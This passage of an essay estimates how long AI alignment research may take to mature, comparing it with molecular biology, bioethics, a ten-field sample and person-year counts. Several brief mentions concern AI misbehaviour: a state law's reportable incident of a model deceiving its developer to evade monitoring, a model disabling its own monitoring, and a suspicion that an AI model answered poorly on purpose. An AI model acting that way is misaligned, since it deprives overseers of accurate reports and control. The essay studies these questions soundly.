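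When biologists had working methods depends on what the methods were for. For finding out how heredity works, they had good methods by the early 1950s, after about 20 years. Alignment researchers want to control AI systems as well as understand them, so 1973 is the better comparison. As for when the methods became standard practice, *Mechanisms in Molecular Biology* says that the field was well established in other parts of biology by the 1970s. Medicine took longer, since a single drug approved in 1982 did not make the methods standard there.

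Other writers get very different answers from the same history. Wyatt (1972), in *When does Information become Knowledge?*, started with Avery's 1944 paper and considered the field established in 1953, after nine years. Zwart (2013), who applied Freud's theory of child development to molecular genetics, started in 1943 and thought the field reached adulthood only in 2003, after 60 years.

### Did patient funding speed it up?

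*Turning Risk Appetite Into Impact* (2026), a May essay from the newsletter FreakTakes, urges donors with money from AI to copy Weaver. It responds to a competition about how to spend possibly hundreds of billions of dollars to "make AI go well". The essay says Weaver put about 80% of his budget into molecular biology for roughly two decades before the double helix, although many key experiments in the first five years failed or barely worked. Its main evidence that this succeeded is that, of the 18 Nobel Prizes researchers in the field had won by 1965, 15 went to people the Foundation had funded, on average about two decades before they won.

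The original claim was about laureates, not prizes. Rees traces it to Weaver, who reported that the geneticist George Beadle had identified 18 Nobel laureates between 1954 and 1965 who had worked on some aspect of molecular biology. Fifteen had received help from the Foundation, on average more than 19 years before the prize. Eighteen separate prizes would be hard to believe, because the Nobel committees gave only 24 in chemistry and medicine in those 12 years. Five of the laureates, including Watson and Crick, shared two prizes in 1962. In the Linda Hall Library's version, all but one of the 18 had Rockefeller money.

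Beadle was not a neutral judge. He won a Nobel Prize in 1958 for work the Foundation supported, so he presumably counted himself. "Some aspect" of the field is also a generous standard, and the count depends on what qualifies.

Even if the figures are right, they don't show that the money helped. Fifteen of 18 is 83%, so if the Foundation supported 83% of the scientists capable of such work, its grantees would have won about 15 prizes even if the grants had made no difference. It may well have supported a large share of them, since Rees says its roughly $2 million a year for natural science was a large percentage of all the research money available in the United States in 1932. Weaver was also trying to pick the most promising people, and good judgement would produce the same statistic as effective grants. Kohler, in *The Management of Science*, describes him choosing projects to fit an elaborate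 plan and then finding competent scientists to carry them out.

A fairer test would compare people Weaver narrowly decided to fund with people he narrowly turned down. That would show whether the grants helped individuals, but not whether they sped up the whole field. Testing that would require similar fields without a funder like Weaver, but Beadle's count started from a field already known to have succeeded.

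The best evidence that the funding mattered is about one person, Delbrück. When the war made it virtually impossible for him to return to his job in Berlin, he took a junior post teaching physics at Vanderbilt University. The Foundation paid half his salary on condition that he had half his time free for biology, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993). In 1967 he told Weaver that without this support he would hardly have been able to make his contributions. People tend to be generous in letters to their benefactors, but without the money Delbrück would probably have spent those years as a full-time physics teacher.

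However, Stent credited the rapid progress after 1953 partly to a sudden increase in government support. Crick worked for Britain's Medical Research Council, whose secretary, according to Kohler, had begun managing research much as Weaver did, at about the same time. Someone else might therefore have supported the field if Weaver had not. Weaver's foresight was also limited. Kohler reports that Weaver, when he took the job, was convinced that quantum mechanics was a flash in the pan.

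Weaver's money probably brought some of the early work forward by several years, but nobody can say whether the field would otherwise have taken 45 or 60 years to reach working methods. The FreakTakes essay doesn't forecast how long alignment will take, and most of its suggestions are for other fields. But if it is right about Weaver, how long a field takes to mature depends partly on how much money it has and how well funders spend it, so a forecaster should compare the two fields' funding before applying molecular biology's timeline to alignment.

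### How closely alignment resembles biology

Biology before 1953 resembles alignment most in its dependence on new instruments. Optical microscopes could not show the structure of a gene, so biologists needed X-ray crystallography, ultracentrifuges and radioactive tracers, several of which Weaver's programme helped bring into biology. Researchers in interpretability, the part of alignment most like biology, also have to invent ways to see what is happening inside a model.

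Molecular biology is also an encouraging example because a single discovery explained many confusing results. The people closest to the field did not expect it. FreakTakes reports that in 1948 the physicist Leo Szilard was still wondering whether the field was too young to risk joining. A forecaster who extrapolated from the pace of the 1930s would have been much too pessimistic about the 1950s.

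But alignment may have no equivalent of the double helix to find. After leaving phages, Delbrück tried the same approach on perception. He studied a simple organism, the fungus *Phycomyces*, which grows toward light, and he again recruited physicists and ran summer workshops at Cold Spring Harbor. The group stayed small and never made a discovery of similar importance. Since the leader and the method were much the same, the phage group probably owed much of its success to the problem it chose. Heredity turned out to depend on one molecule with a simple structure, which nobody knew in advance.

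Cells, unlike AI models, also stayed much the same while biologists studied them. A phage strain that Delbrück recommended in 1944 was still much the same virus when biologists finished working out the genetic code in 1966, so 20 years of results could accumulate. AI companies replace their models every few months. Researchers can partly get around this by agreeing to study a few models that anyone can download, since those never change. They would still have to show that the results apply to newer models. Biologists had the advantage that all living things use nearly the same genetic code, but the bacteria and phages they knew best still gave them little reason to expect genes split into pieces.

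The order of events may also be different. Biologists understood the basic mechanism of heredity about 20 years before they could edit genes at will, while AI researchers could edit their models from the beginning. A model is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can change any of them, run the model again and compare the results. Not having to wait for an equivalent of recombinant DNA is a reason to expect working methods in less than 40 years. But researchers usually don't know which numbers to change, and a biologist with perfect editing tools would have had the same problem without knowing the genetic code.

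Developers mostly change a model's behaviour by training it, which is more like breeding than genetic engineering. Farmers bred better crops and animals for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. Breeding works well for traits the breeder can see, such as a cow's milk yield, and poorly for traits that appear only in conditions the herd has never experienced. If alignment researchers mainly need to control behaviour they can observe, they may not need anything like molecular biology. If they need to know what a model will do when it is unsupervised and more capable than they are, the 40 years biologists took to get from Weaver's first grants to recombinant DNA are more relevant.

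## Bioethics as the comparison

Bioethicists study what doctors and medical researchers may do to people, and who gets to decide. Unlike cryptographers and molecular biologists, who produced techniques, bioethicists mainly produce norms, such as the rule that researchers must get people's informed consent before experimenting on them. Alignment may need norms too, such as rules about what developers must check before they release a model. Some of bioethicists' norms became American law within about a decade. That speed is encouraging, but the comparison looks less encouraging when we consider whether the resulting safeguards work.

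One possible starting date is 1947, when American judges at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors of crimes that included experiments on prisoners. The judges listed ten conditions for acceptable research, now called the Nuremberg Code, beginning with voluntary consent. Many American researchers thought the Code was meant for Nazis and did not change their practices. In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, described 22 studies in which respected researchers had endangered people, mostly without telling them. In one, doctors injected live cancer cells into elderly hospital patients.

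The later date suits a comparison with alignment better, because hardly anyone worked on these questions full time before the 1960s. Dating bioethics from 1947 is like dating alignment from 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might give a machine a purpose they didn't really want.

### How an argument became a legal requirement

For most of the twentieth century, doctors were the recognised authorities on medical ethics in the United States, but they did little with that authority. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) attributes the rise of bioethics largely to this neglect. In his account, new treatments such as heart transplants raised questions that most doctors saw as distractions from practising medicine, so theologians and philosophers took them up. He was studying past fields for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted lessons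 for funding research on risks from AI.

Muehlhauser relies heavily on Robert Baker, a historian of medical ethics. Baker says that from 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles. European doctors faced the same new technologies as American doctors, but their professional bodies kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists there had much less influence. The Royal Dutch Medical Association, for example, negotiated the practice of euthanasia with the Dutch authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision.

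Philanthropists paid for much of the newcomers' early work. The Hastings Center, an independent institute near New York, began in 1969 with money from John D. Rockefeller III, the Rockefeller Foundation and others. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation funded the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Muehlhauser puts the total from the late 1960s through the 1970s at $10–20 million.

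In July 1972 a journalist revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent 40 years watching syphilis progress in about 400 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors had withheld treatment even after penicillin became the standard cure. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. To qualify for federal health research grants, institutions now had to set up review boards with the power to stop a study of human subjects. The act also created a national commission to work out the principles behind such rules.

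The commission turned to people who had already been thinking about the subject. Tom Beauchamp of the Kennedy Institute was the main writer of its Belmont Report, which the commission finished in 1978 and the government published in 1979. The report sets out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. Also in 1979, Beauchamp and James Childress published the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. In 1991 more than a dozen federal agencies adopted a shared set of regulations, known as the Common Rule.

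Bioethicists also took over teaching. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% of schools did by 1984. Publishers had produced no textbooks while no school required the subject, so teachers used the one by Beauchamp and Childress. Ethics committees, which advise on difficult cases, spread through hospitals even faster. A 1983 survey found them in 4.3% of large hospitals, and two years later, after a presidential commission had published a model law for creating them, 60% of hospitals had one. The jump is so large that the two surveys may not have covered similar hospitals.

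The scandal got Congress to act, but donors had already been paying people to prepare the ideas. Muehlhauser thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without the donors, though he admits that this is hard to know and that he relied on a few published histories. He also thinks the donors were lucky to have such a large effect. He picked his cases partly because they resembled AI safety in 2016, so we can't use them to estimate how often this kind of effort succeeds. His shorter studies include two fields that stalled, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology.

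Baker's explanation suggests that outsiders may struggle to repeat American bioethicists' success with AI. AI companies employ many of the leading alignment researchers and write their own safety plans, so they haven't neglected alignment the way American doctors neglected ethics. Outsiders may therefore end up with as little influence as bioethicists had in Europe.

### Years to each end point

| End point | Event that could mark it | Years from 1947 | Years from 1966 |
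|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining | The Kennedy Institute opens (1971) | 24 | 5 |
| Self-sustaining | Most medical schools require a course (1984) | 37 | 18 |
| Agreed definitions | The Belmont Report and the textbook (1979) | 32 | 13 |
| Working methods | Not shown by 2026 | At least 79 | At least 60 |
| Standard practice | The National Research Act (1974) | 27 | 8 |
| Standard practice | The Common Rule (1991) | 44 | 25 |
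| Standard practice | Certification of ethics consultants (2018) | 71 | 52 |

The year 1984 is a better marker of a self-sustaining field than 1971, because by 1984 medical schools needed ethics teachers whether or not any foundation was interested. The 1979 texts gave bioethicists a shared vocabulary, but not agreement on what the words require in a given case. The Common Rule seems the fairest marker of standard practice in research. The 2018 date marks the start of a voluntary certificate for people who advise hospitals on ethical problems, and many of them work without one.

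Counting from 1966, that gives 18 years to a self-sustaining field, 13 to agreed but loose definitions and 25 to standard practice. The order is odd compared with cryptography, where exact definitions and methods that met them came before good encryption became routine. Congress made review boards compulsory five years before the government published the principles they were supposed to apply. There was no proof then that the boards worked, and nobody has shown it in the more than 50 years since.

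### Do review boards protect people?

Review boards exist to protect the people in studies, so they count as a working method only if those people fare better than they would without the boards. Coleman and Bouësseau (2008) complained in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?* that countries were spending more and more on such boards without checking whether participants fared better.

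*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 empirical studies of research ethics review. None was a controlled trial. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none of those defined either term in a measurable way. Most of the research was about procedure, such as how long approval took or, in one study, how many sheets of paper were used. Only seven of the 198 studies examined the views of research participants.

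*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes how Lidz and colleagues documented 104 board reviews at 10 large medical institutions. Boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of the reviews, but half of the reviews included no comparison of the study's risks and benefits, although federal rules require one for approval. Members may have weighed the risks privately before the meeting, but the pattern still suggests that boards concentrate on the part of a proposal that is easiest to correct.

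*Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examines how two federal agencies oversee about 2,300 boards. One agency aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, and the other averaged 133. Inspectors check only whether a board follows the regulations, and neither agency had assessed how well boards protect people. Some experts told the GAO that there was no good evidence even for the practices they recommended, such as managing members' conflicts of interest.

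GAO recommended that the health department (HHS) bring people together to examine ways of measuring IRB effectiveness and adopt them as appropriate. HHS's *Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024) summarises an October 2024 meeting at which experts discussed four approaches, including asking research participants about their experience. GAO then marked the recommendation as implemented, although the department had adopted no new measure.

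The boards may still be useful. Nothing like the Tuskegee study seems to have happened in the United States since they became compulsory, although lawsuits, journalists and changed attitudes may deserve some of the credit. In 1969 a government panel made up mostly of doctors considered whether to end the Tuskegee study and recommended continuing it. A board with written rules and members from outside medicine might have decided differently, which suggests that the details of review matter.

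A proper test would have to be very large, because serious harm in research is rare. If a better kind of review cut avoidable serious harm from two participants in a thousand to one, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if they assigned whole boards to one kind of review or the other. Even a study of this size would not help with the worst alignment failures, which may never have happened before. A compulsory safety procedure for AI could therefore last for decades without anyone learning whether it prevents such failures.

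### What "mature" means for a field that produces norms

Bioethicists can't prove that a norm is correct the way cryptographers can prove that a scheme meets a definition, because any such argument relies on other moral beliefs, which someone else may reject. But outsiders can still check whether people follow the norm and whether it has the effects its supporters promised. Bioethicists have been very successful at getting people to follow their norms, at least formally, but they know little about the effects.

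Bioethics looks much less mature when judged by how many of its questions it has settled. According to a retrospective published by The Hastings Center, most of its early topics have persisted, including end-of-life care, genetics and the fair distribution of health care. Its first major project was on how to determine death from the state of the brain, where "old questions remain and new ones have emerged". One early topic, global population growth, did fade, largely because birth rates fell in developed countries.

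Bioethicists could reply that they have settled more than this suggests. Hardly anyone now defends deceiving patients in order to experiment on them, whereas in 1966 respected researchers did it and published the results. Research may also be unable to settle the remaining questions, because people disagree about what makes life valuable. If so, bioethics would never count as mature by a standard that required it to answer them.

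People can also agree on rules without agreeing on the reasons. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked with the national commission, recalled that its members often reached the same verdict on a particular kind of experiment and then gave different justifications. A field that needs rules soon can use that kind of agreement, but the agreement is likely to break down when the justifications support different verdicts on a new case.

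### Whose values, and whose rules

The argument for comparing alignment to bioethics is that alignment isn't purely technical. A system that does what its developers intend could still harm everyone else, so somebody has to decide whose wishes it should follow. Some people treat that decision as a separate part of alignment. A safety technique also achieves nothing if developers skip it to save time. Bioethicists dealt with both kinds of problem. They first found principles that people with different religions and philosophies could accept, then got those principles into regulations backed by money.

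Medical researchers already knew how to comply with bioethics rules. A doctor can start asking for consent on the day a rule takes effect, but a developer legally required to build a model that never deceives its users may not know how, and no legislature can supply the method. The bioethics dates therefore help in estimating how long it takes to agree on rules and enforce them, but are almost no help in estimating how long alignment researchers will need to find working methods.

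The best-known objection to the comparison concerns the rules themselves. By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and reviewers noticed that many had converged on something close to the four principles in Beauchamp and Childress's textbook (respect for autonomy, beneficence, avoiding harm, and justice). Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that this agreement was shallow, because companies and their critics can both endorse "fairness" while meaning different things by it. He also thought that principles had worked in medicine because of four things that AI development lacked:

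- Common aims: doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI company's main duty is to its shareholders.
- Professional history and norms: the American Medical Association wrote its first code of ethics in 1847, and doctors have revised their standards after scandals and as treatments changed. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no such tradition.
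- Proven methods for applying principles: ethics committees, licensing boards and a stock of past cases help doctors turn a principle into a decision about a particular patient.
- Accountability: a negligent doctor can lose the right to practise. A software engineer whom a professional body expels can go on working.

To show why the last point matters, Mittelstadt cited a meta-analysis in which merely having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour at work. Codes made a difference only where organisations enforced them and built them into their culture.

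His first two points are weaker if AI is compared with medical research instead of ordinary treatment. The doctors who ran the Tuskegee study belonged to a profession with common aims and a long ethical tradition, but neither protected the men they studied. Researchers want knowledge, while patients want to get well, and Congress imposed outside review because it could no longer trust researchers to put patients first. AI companies and the public similarly lack a common aim, which is more a reason to want outside rules for AI than to expect them to fail.

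"Proven" is also too strong a word for medicine's methods, because little is known about what review boards achieve. Mittelstadt did concede that principles had not been an unqualified success even in medicine. He was also writing about AI ethics in general, including privacy and fairness, where people find it harder to agree on a goal than in cases such as stopping a model from disabling its own monitoring.

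### After the state AI laws

Accountability is the difference that has changed most since 2019. That year, Mittelstadt wrote that stronger legal and professional mechanisms seemed "unlikely in the near term". *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argued that AI had no equivalent of the medical profession on which to impose standards.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed in September 2025, applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Companies may not retaliate against employees who warn the authorities about such risks. The law also defines at least one alignment failure, because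 the incidents companies must report include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois followed with laws built on the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates a state office to run the scheme. Registration opened in November, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported a new enforcement team a week later. Illinois requires yearly audits by independent outside auditors from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the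 other two states have no equivalent requirement.

Alignment was between 12 and 17 years old when California passed its law, by the forum commenter's dating. The pace was similar in bioethics, where Congress passed the National Research Act 8 years after Beecher's article and 27 after Nuremberg. No disaster like Tuskegee preceded the AI laws. California's legislators acted on a stated "concern" that advanced systems could cause catastrophes.

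Mittelstadt's argument still holds in a narrower form. Society still doesn't license AI developers. The largest fine for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that has to arrange an audit, whereas a doctor who loses their licence loses their livelihood. An earlier draft of California's bill included yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), but the final law leaves them out. In another analysis, the committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch". The laws also haven't given companies and the public a common aim, or given developers a shared professional tradition.

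AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, makes a reasonable case for starting with light regulation, arguing that compulsory transparency is the right first step when a technology changes faster than lawmakers can write detailed rules. Early bioethics regulation was also mostly about procedure, and regulators extended it over the next 17 years.

The lack of proven methods is harder to fix by legislation. The three laws require companies to have a plan and follow it, but let them decide most of what it contains. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois audits as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes operate as intended. This makes companies more accountable, but an auditor could confirm that a company ran every test in its plan without learning whether the tests would catch a dangerous model. Federal inspectors of review boards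 have been in much the same position for decades. The AI laws do at least require companies to report certain failures, and from 2028 New York's office must publish anonymised information each year about the incidents it has reviewed.

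## Two attempts to measure: a sample of ten fields and a count of person-years

People who compare alignment with cryptography or molecular biology are choosing from fields that succeeded well enough for someone to write their history. A fairer sample would include fields that stalled, with every field dated by the same rule. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment, working with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put together a small sample of this kind in about 2021. In early 2026, an alignment researcher estimated how much work older projects had taken rather than how many years.

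### Ten fields that aimed at a technology

Snodin and Kinniment picked ten academic fields whose main goal was to develop a technology. They called a field self-sustaining once it could attract money and skilled people without relying on any particular small group of researchers or funders. In practice they looked for steady funding from varied sources, many research groups applying for it, and agreement among researchers about their goals and main problems. The last condition overlaps slightly with the "agreed definitions" end point.

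Snodin and Kinniment, in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, gave a reason for each date:

| Field | Self-sustaining from | Main reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Several countries admit to having fusion programmes |
| Artificial intelligence | 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop brings researchers together |
| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | First fully solid lithium battery |
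| Quantum computing | 1996 | The US government announces its interest |
| Genetic circuits | 2000 | Two papers in one issue of *Nature* |
| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | New US funding, and several active groups |
| RNA vaccines | 2005 | A way to avoid dangerous inflammation |
| Clean meat (grown from cells) | 2013 | Public tasting of a burger |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Not by 2021 | |
| Engineered negligible senescence (repairing the damage of ageing) | Not by 2021 | |

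Each count starts from the year when someone first deliberately worked on the technology. The eight successful fields took 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years, so the median is 18.

That median leaves out the two fields that had not yet matured, which were already 31 and 40 years old. Both had passed 26 years, so they belong in the slower half of the ten. The middle two times are then 19 and 26 years, which raises the median to 22.5 years.

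The average is harder to calculate, because nobody knows when the two unfinished fields will mature. Snodin used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and got an average of 31 years. But clean meat took 63 years, the only known time above 40, so the method in effect counts both unfinished fields as taking 63 years too. The eight known times add up to 188, and (188 + 63 + 63) / 10 is 31.4. If either field never matures, there is no finite average. Snodin warned that these figures were not forecasts for a typical field, partly because he and Kinniment had favoured big technologies, which may be slower.

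Although the start dates all followed one rule, a commenter suspected that the count for clean meat began when someone first had the idea, while the count for genetic circuits began much later in that field's development. This might explain why clean meat was the slowest field and genetic circuits the fastest. Snodin replied that he knew of nobody working on genetic circuits until long after the 1950s, when Willem van Eelen was already trying to develop clean meat.

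The reply is consistent with the rule, but someone could reasonably choose a different rule. A plan for making clean meat on a large scale appeared in 2005, and counting from then gives 8 years instead of 63. In 1961, François Jacob and Jacques Monod described how natural gene circuits work, and counting from then gives 39 years instead of 5. With both changes, clean meat would become one of the fastest fields and genetic circuits the slowest. The median of the eight would still be 18, which is a good reason to use it instead of the average. The sample is therefore more informative about fields in general than about any one of them.

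Someone who learns that alignment will be self-sustaining by a certain date learns that people will be working on the problem, but not when they will solve it. Snodin and Kinniment were unsure whether fusion became self-sustaining in 1955, but any nearby date leads to the same conclusion. Fusion researchers have had secure funding for about 70 years, and no power station runs on fusion. RNA vaccine researchers were much quicker. Regulators authorised the first vaccines in 2020, 15 years after the field became self-sustaining. A field can also stop being self-sustaining, as Snodin thought AI itself arguably did at some point between 1960 and 2000.

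### How good is the sample?

Snodin and Kinniment also recorded which of 29 conditions each field met each year, such as having a prototype or the support of a prestigious person. A field that met fewer than 13 of them was unlikely to become self-sustaining the next year, and one that met more than 20 was quite likely to.

Part of that pattern may come from how they collected the data. They usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field, and the same person judged both the conditions and the year in which the field matured. Someone unsure between several years might choose the one in which several conditions changed. Snodin checked for this and found that the number of conditions met was suspiciously good at distinguishing the year of maturity from the years on either side. He also saw an innocent explanation, since fields sometimes have sudden turning points. In 1994, for example, Peter Shor showed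 that a quantum computer could break widely used encryption, and governments became interested almost at once.

Ten fields is also a small sample. Kinniment wrote up an eleventh, reusable spaceflight, which the pair didn't use. Adding one more field could have moved the median of 22.5 to anywhere between 19 and 26, depending on how long that field took.

The most useful finding for donors is that patient money doesn't seem to be enough on its own. All eight successful fields had at least $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) from funders willing to accept failure before the fields became self-sustaining, though that funding sometimes began more than ten years earlier. The two unsuccessful fields had also had that much for a decade or more. Warren Weaver's grants may still have sped up molecular biology.

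The two unsuccessful fields differed from the rest in that neither had an early prototype and mainstream scientists had criticised both. Snodin took this as only weak evidence that prototypes and mainstream acceptance matter, because he and Kinniment knew of these two fields through futurist circles, where people are drawn to ambitious ideas that other scientists doubt.

### Fields that stalled

Muehlhauser found the same kind of hostility in the two stalled fields he examined. One was cryonics, preserving people at low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can revive them. It began in the 1960s, but by the mid-2010s companies had preserved only about 250 people. The other was molecular nanotechnology, Eric Drexler's proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines. This is essentially the same field as atomically precise manufacturing in the ten-field sample, so the two studies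 include three distinct failures between them.

In both cases, Muehlhauser thought, advocates sought popular attention before doing much technical work, and were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields. Those scientists then tried to keep them out. According to one cryonicist, who may be biased, researchers who study the effects of cold on living tissue threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. When the US government began spending heavily on nanotechnology, officials largely left Drexler out and paid for more feasible chemistry and materials science. Snodin and Kinniment date the success of DNA nanotechnology to 2001 partly because of that spending.

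Muehlhauser stressed that he was very unsure whether bad relations had made any difference. The simplest explanation is that the goals may be unachievable, in which case the scientists' hostility resulted from the problem rather than causing it. The distinction matters for alignment because better relations with other researchers would help a field held back by hostility, but not one whose goal is unachievable.

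Snodin and Kinniment had trouble identifying failed fields like these, which made some progress and then stalled, and finding data on them. Missing such fields causes survivorship bias, and here the effect could be large. With two failures among ten fields, the median is 22.5 years. If the researchers had found four more fields that never matured, the median of the fourteen would be 44.5 years. With six more, half of the sixteen would have failed, and there would be no median.

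The true failure rate may well be that high, since Mullins thought that most groups like the phage researchers never become established specialties. Alignment has already got further than many of them, so it has a better chance of surviving than a new field does. But someone who says that alignment needs 30 more years is usually assuming that it will succeed, and a list of successful fields can't provide evidence for that.

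A much larger data set doesn't fix this. In *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022) examined about 1.5 million papers on the arXiv preprint site, sorted under 175 subject labels. They measured each label's share of the year's papers and reported that fields consistently rise and then fall. But before fitting their curve, they dropped fields that had less than ten years of activity, more than one peak, or a peak within three years of the beginning or end of the data. Of the 72 fields left, 66 fitted the curve well. These rules excluded fields that died out early, revived or kept growing, so the consistency comes partly from the selection.

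The curve has two adjustable numbers, one for when the field peaks and one for how spread out its activity is. Singh and colleagues subtracted the first from each field's age and divided the result by the second, which placed all 72 fields on a single timeline. Comparing fields at the same stage, they found that papers averaged about two authors early on and between four and five late. But the rescaling removes the number of years, which a forecaster needs, and nobody can apply it to alignment until alignment has peaked. A field's share of papers can also fall without its output falling. The total number of papers on the site doubled every six years, so a field whose share halved in that time was still publishing as much as before.

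### Counting work instead of years

Years are a poor measure if one field has ten researchers and another has ten thousand. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), an essay on LessWrong apparently by Roger Dearnaley, uses person-years instead. A person-year is one person's full-time work for a year.

The author began with a diagram by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, that shows how hard alignment might be. It has five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is a famous question in computer science, which asks whether every problem whose solution a computer can check quickly is also one that it can solve quickly. The author thought it would be extremely valuable to know where alignment belongs on this scale. If it is as hard as the Apollo programme, which cost about $200 billion in today's money, governments and companies could afford to solve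 it. If it is like P versus NP, he thought the only rational course would be to stop before building AI systems more capable than people. (Some people think that even steam-engine difficulty could be fatal, because engineers learned from the boilers that exploded.)

He then asked AI models to estimate the work behind each label:

| Undertaking | Period | Person-years | Work included |
|---|---|---|---|
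| Steam-engine safety | 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 | Safety only |
| Rocketry through Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million | All of it |
| P versus NP | 1971–2026 | 3,000–6,000 so far | The problem and some related theory |
| AI safety and alignment | 2001–2026 | 3,600–27,000 so far | Safety, and some theory of how models learn |

He then asked how far each older project had got with as much work as alignment has had. By his estimates, steam-engine safety reached 3,600 person-years in about 1870. By then engineers had good safety valves, physicists had worked out much of the theory of heat, and inspectors had been checking boilers for about a decade, but 75–88% of the work remained. At 10,000 person-years, in the 1880s, the work was nearly done, and at 27,000 it was finished or nearly so. Hardly anyone in alignment would claim to be nearly finished, so he concluded that alignment is probably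 harder than making boilers safe.

Rocketry reached 3,600 person-years in 1945, when German V-2 rockets could fly 200 miles. It reached 27,000 in 1954, when an American rocket could fly about as far and most informed observers would have said that a crewed Moon landing was decades or generations away. The author felt that alignment is further along than rocketry was then, partly because investors are betting that companies will be able to build and control human-level AI. That is weak evidence about control, since investors can profit for years from systems that nobody could control if they became much more capable.

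He thought P versus NP was a good comparison only for someone who believes that most current alignment work will be useless for systems far more capable than people, and that success depends on some abstract advance that few people are working on or that nobody has thought of. He was sceptical of both claims, because safety in most fields comes from adding precautions and fixing problems until the risk is low enough.

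A common reason for holding those beliefs is that control methods may stop working once an AI system is clever enough to understand them. The author offered himself as a counterexample. He understands how hormones such as oxytocin make people love their families, and he thinks he could have resisted their effects, but he chose to marry and have a child anyway. So a simple incentive can work on a mind that fully understands it. But by his own account he is only weakly aligned with evolutionary fitness. He has considered becoming a sperm donor, which would serve it well, but never got around to it. If evolution is compared to an AI developer, it produced someone who enjoys the reward but neglects the goal, which is one of the failures alignment researchers worry about.

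He therefore placed alignment between steam engines and Apollo, and guessed that it is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% if the routine work that AI might take over is excluded. He called this a gut feeling. It rests mostly on progress in the past five years or so, such as researchers learning to build deliberately misaligned models to test their methods on. He used the person-year figures to narrow down the difficulty, but did not calculate the 10% from them.

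### Checking the person-years

The historical inputs are rough, and some of the arithmetic doesn't work. The four parts of the steam-engine estimate add up to 12,600–29,500 person-years, so the low end is below the stated 15,000. The largest part is boiler inspection. The AI model put it at 10,000–20,000 person-years but described it as 500 to 1,500 inspectors working for 45 years, which comes to 22,500–67,500. The model's figure could still be right if there were that many inspectors only towards the end. If not, the total for boiler safety is between 25,000 and 77,000 person-years.

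If boiler inspectors aren't counted, steam-engine safety took only 2,600–9,500 person-years, and alignment may already have had more work than that. Inspecting boilers is more like running a standard safety test on each new AI model than inventing the test. The smaller figure therefore seems the better comparison for estimating when alignment will have working methods, and it makes alignment look harder.

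Of the three historical figures, only the one for boilers counts safety work alone. The rocketry figure includes everyone who designed engines, built launch pads or wrote guidance software, while the alignment figure excludes the people who make AI systems more capable. The author acknowledged that safety work in rocketry was hard to separate from the rest. If a twentieth of the work was about safety, Apollo's figure would fall from about 3.5 million person-years to about 175,000. That is still more than the figure for boiler safety, but the two would be much closer on the scale where he placed alignment.

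He combined the lowest and highest of several AI estimates to get his range for alignment. With similar instructions, one of Claude's ranges was 5,300–8,700 person-years and one of ChatGPT's was 12,000–26,000. He found no clear reason for the disagreement, and half-seriously considered whether one of the models was giving poor answers on purpose.

A headcount offers a partial check. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. McAleese's estimates three years earlier were 300 and 100.

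If a field has always grown by the same fraction *g* each year, its total work so far is roughly its current size divided by ln(1 + *g*). The 2026 essay puts growth at about 20% a year, which gives 1,100 / ln(1.2), or about 6,000 person-years. McAleese's two totals imply growth closer to 40%, though part of the increase may come from more thorough counting. At that rate the total is only about 3,300 person-years, because more of the people joined the field recently.

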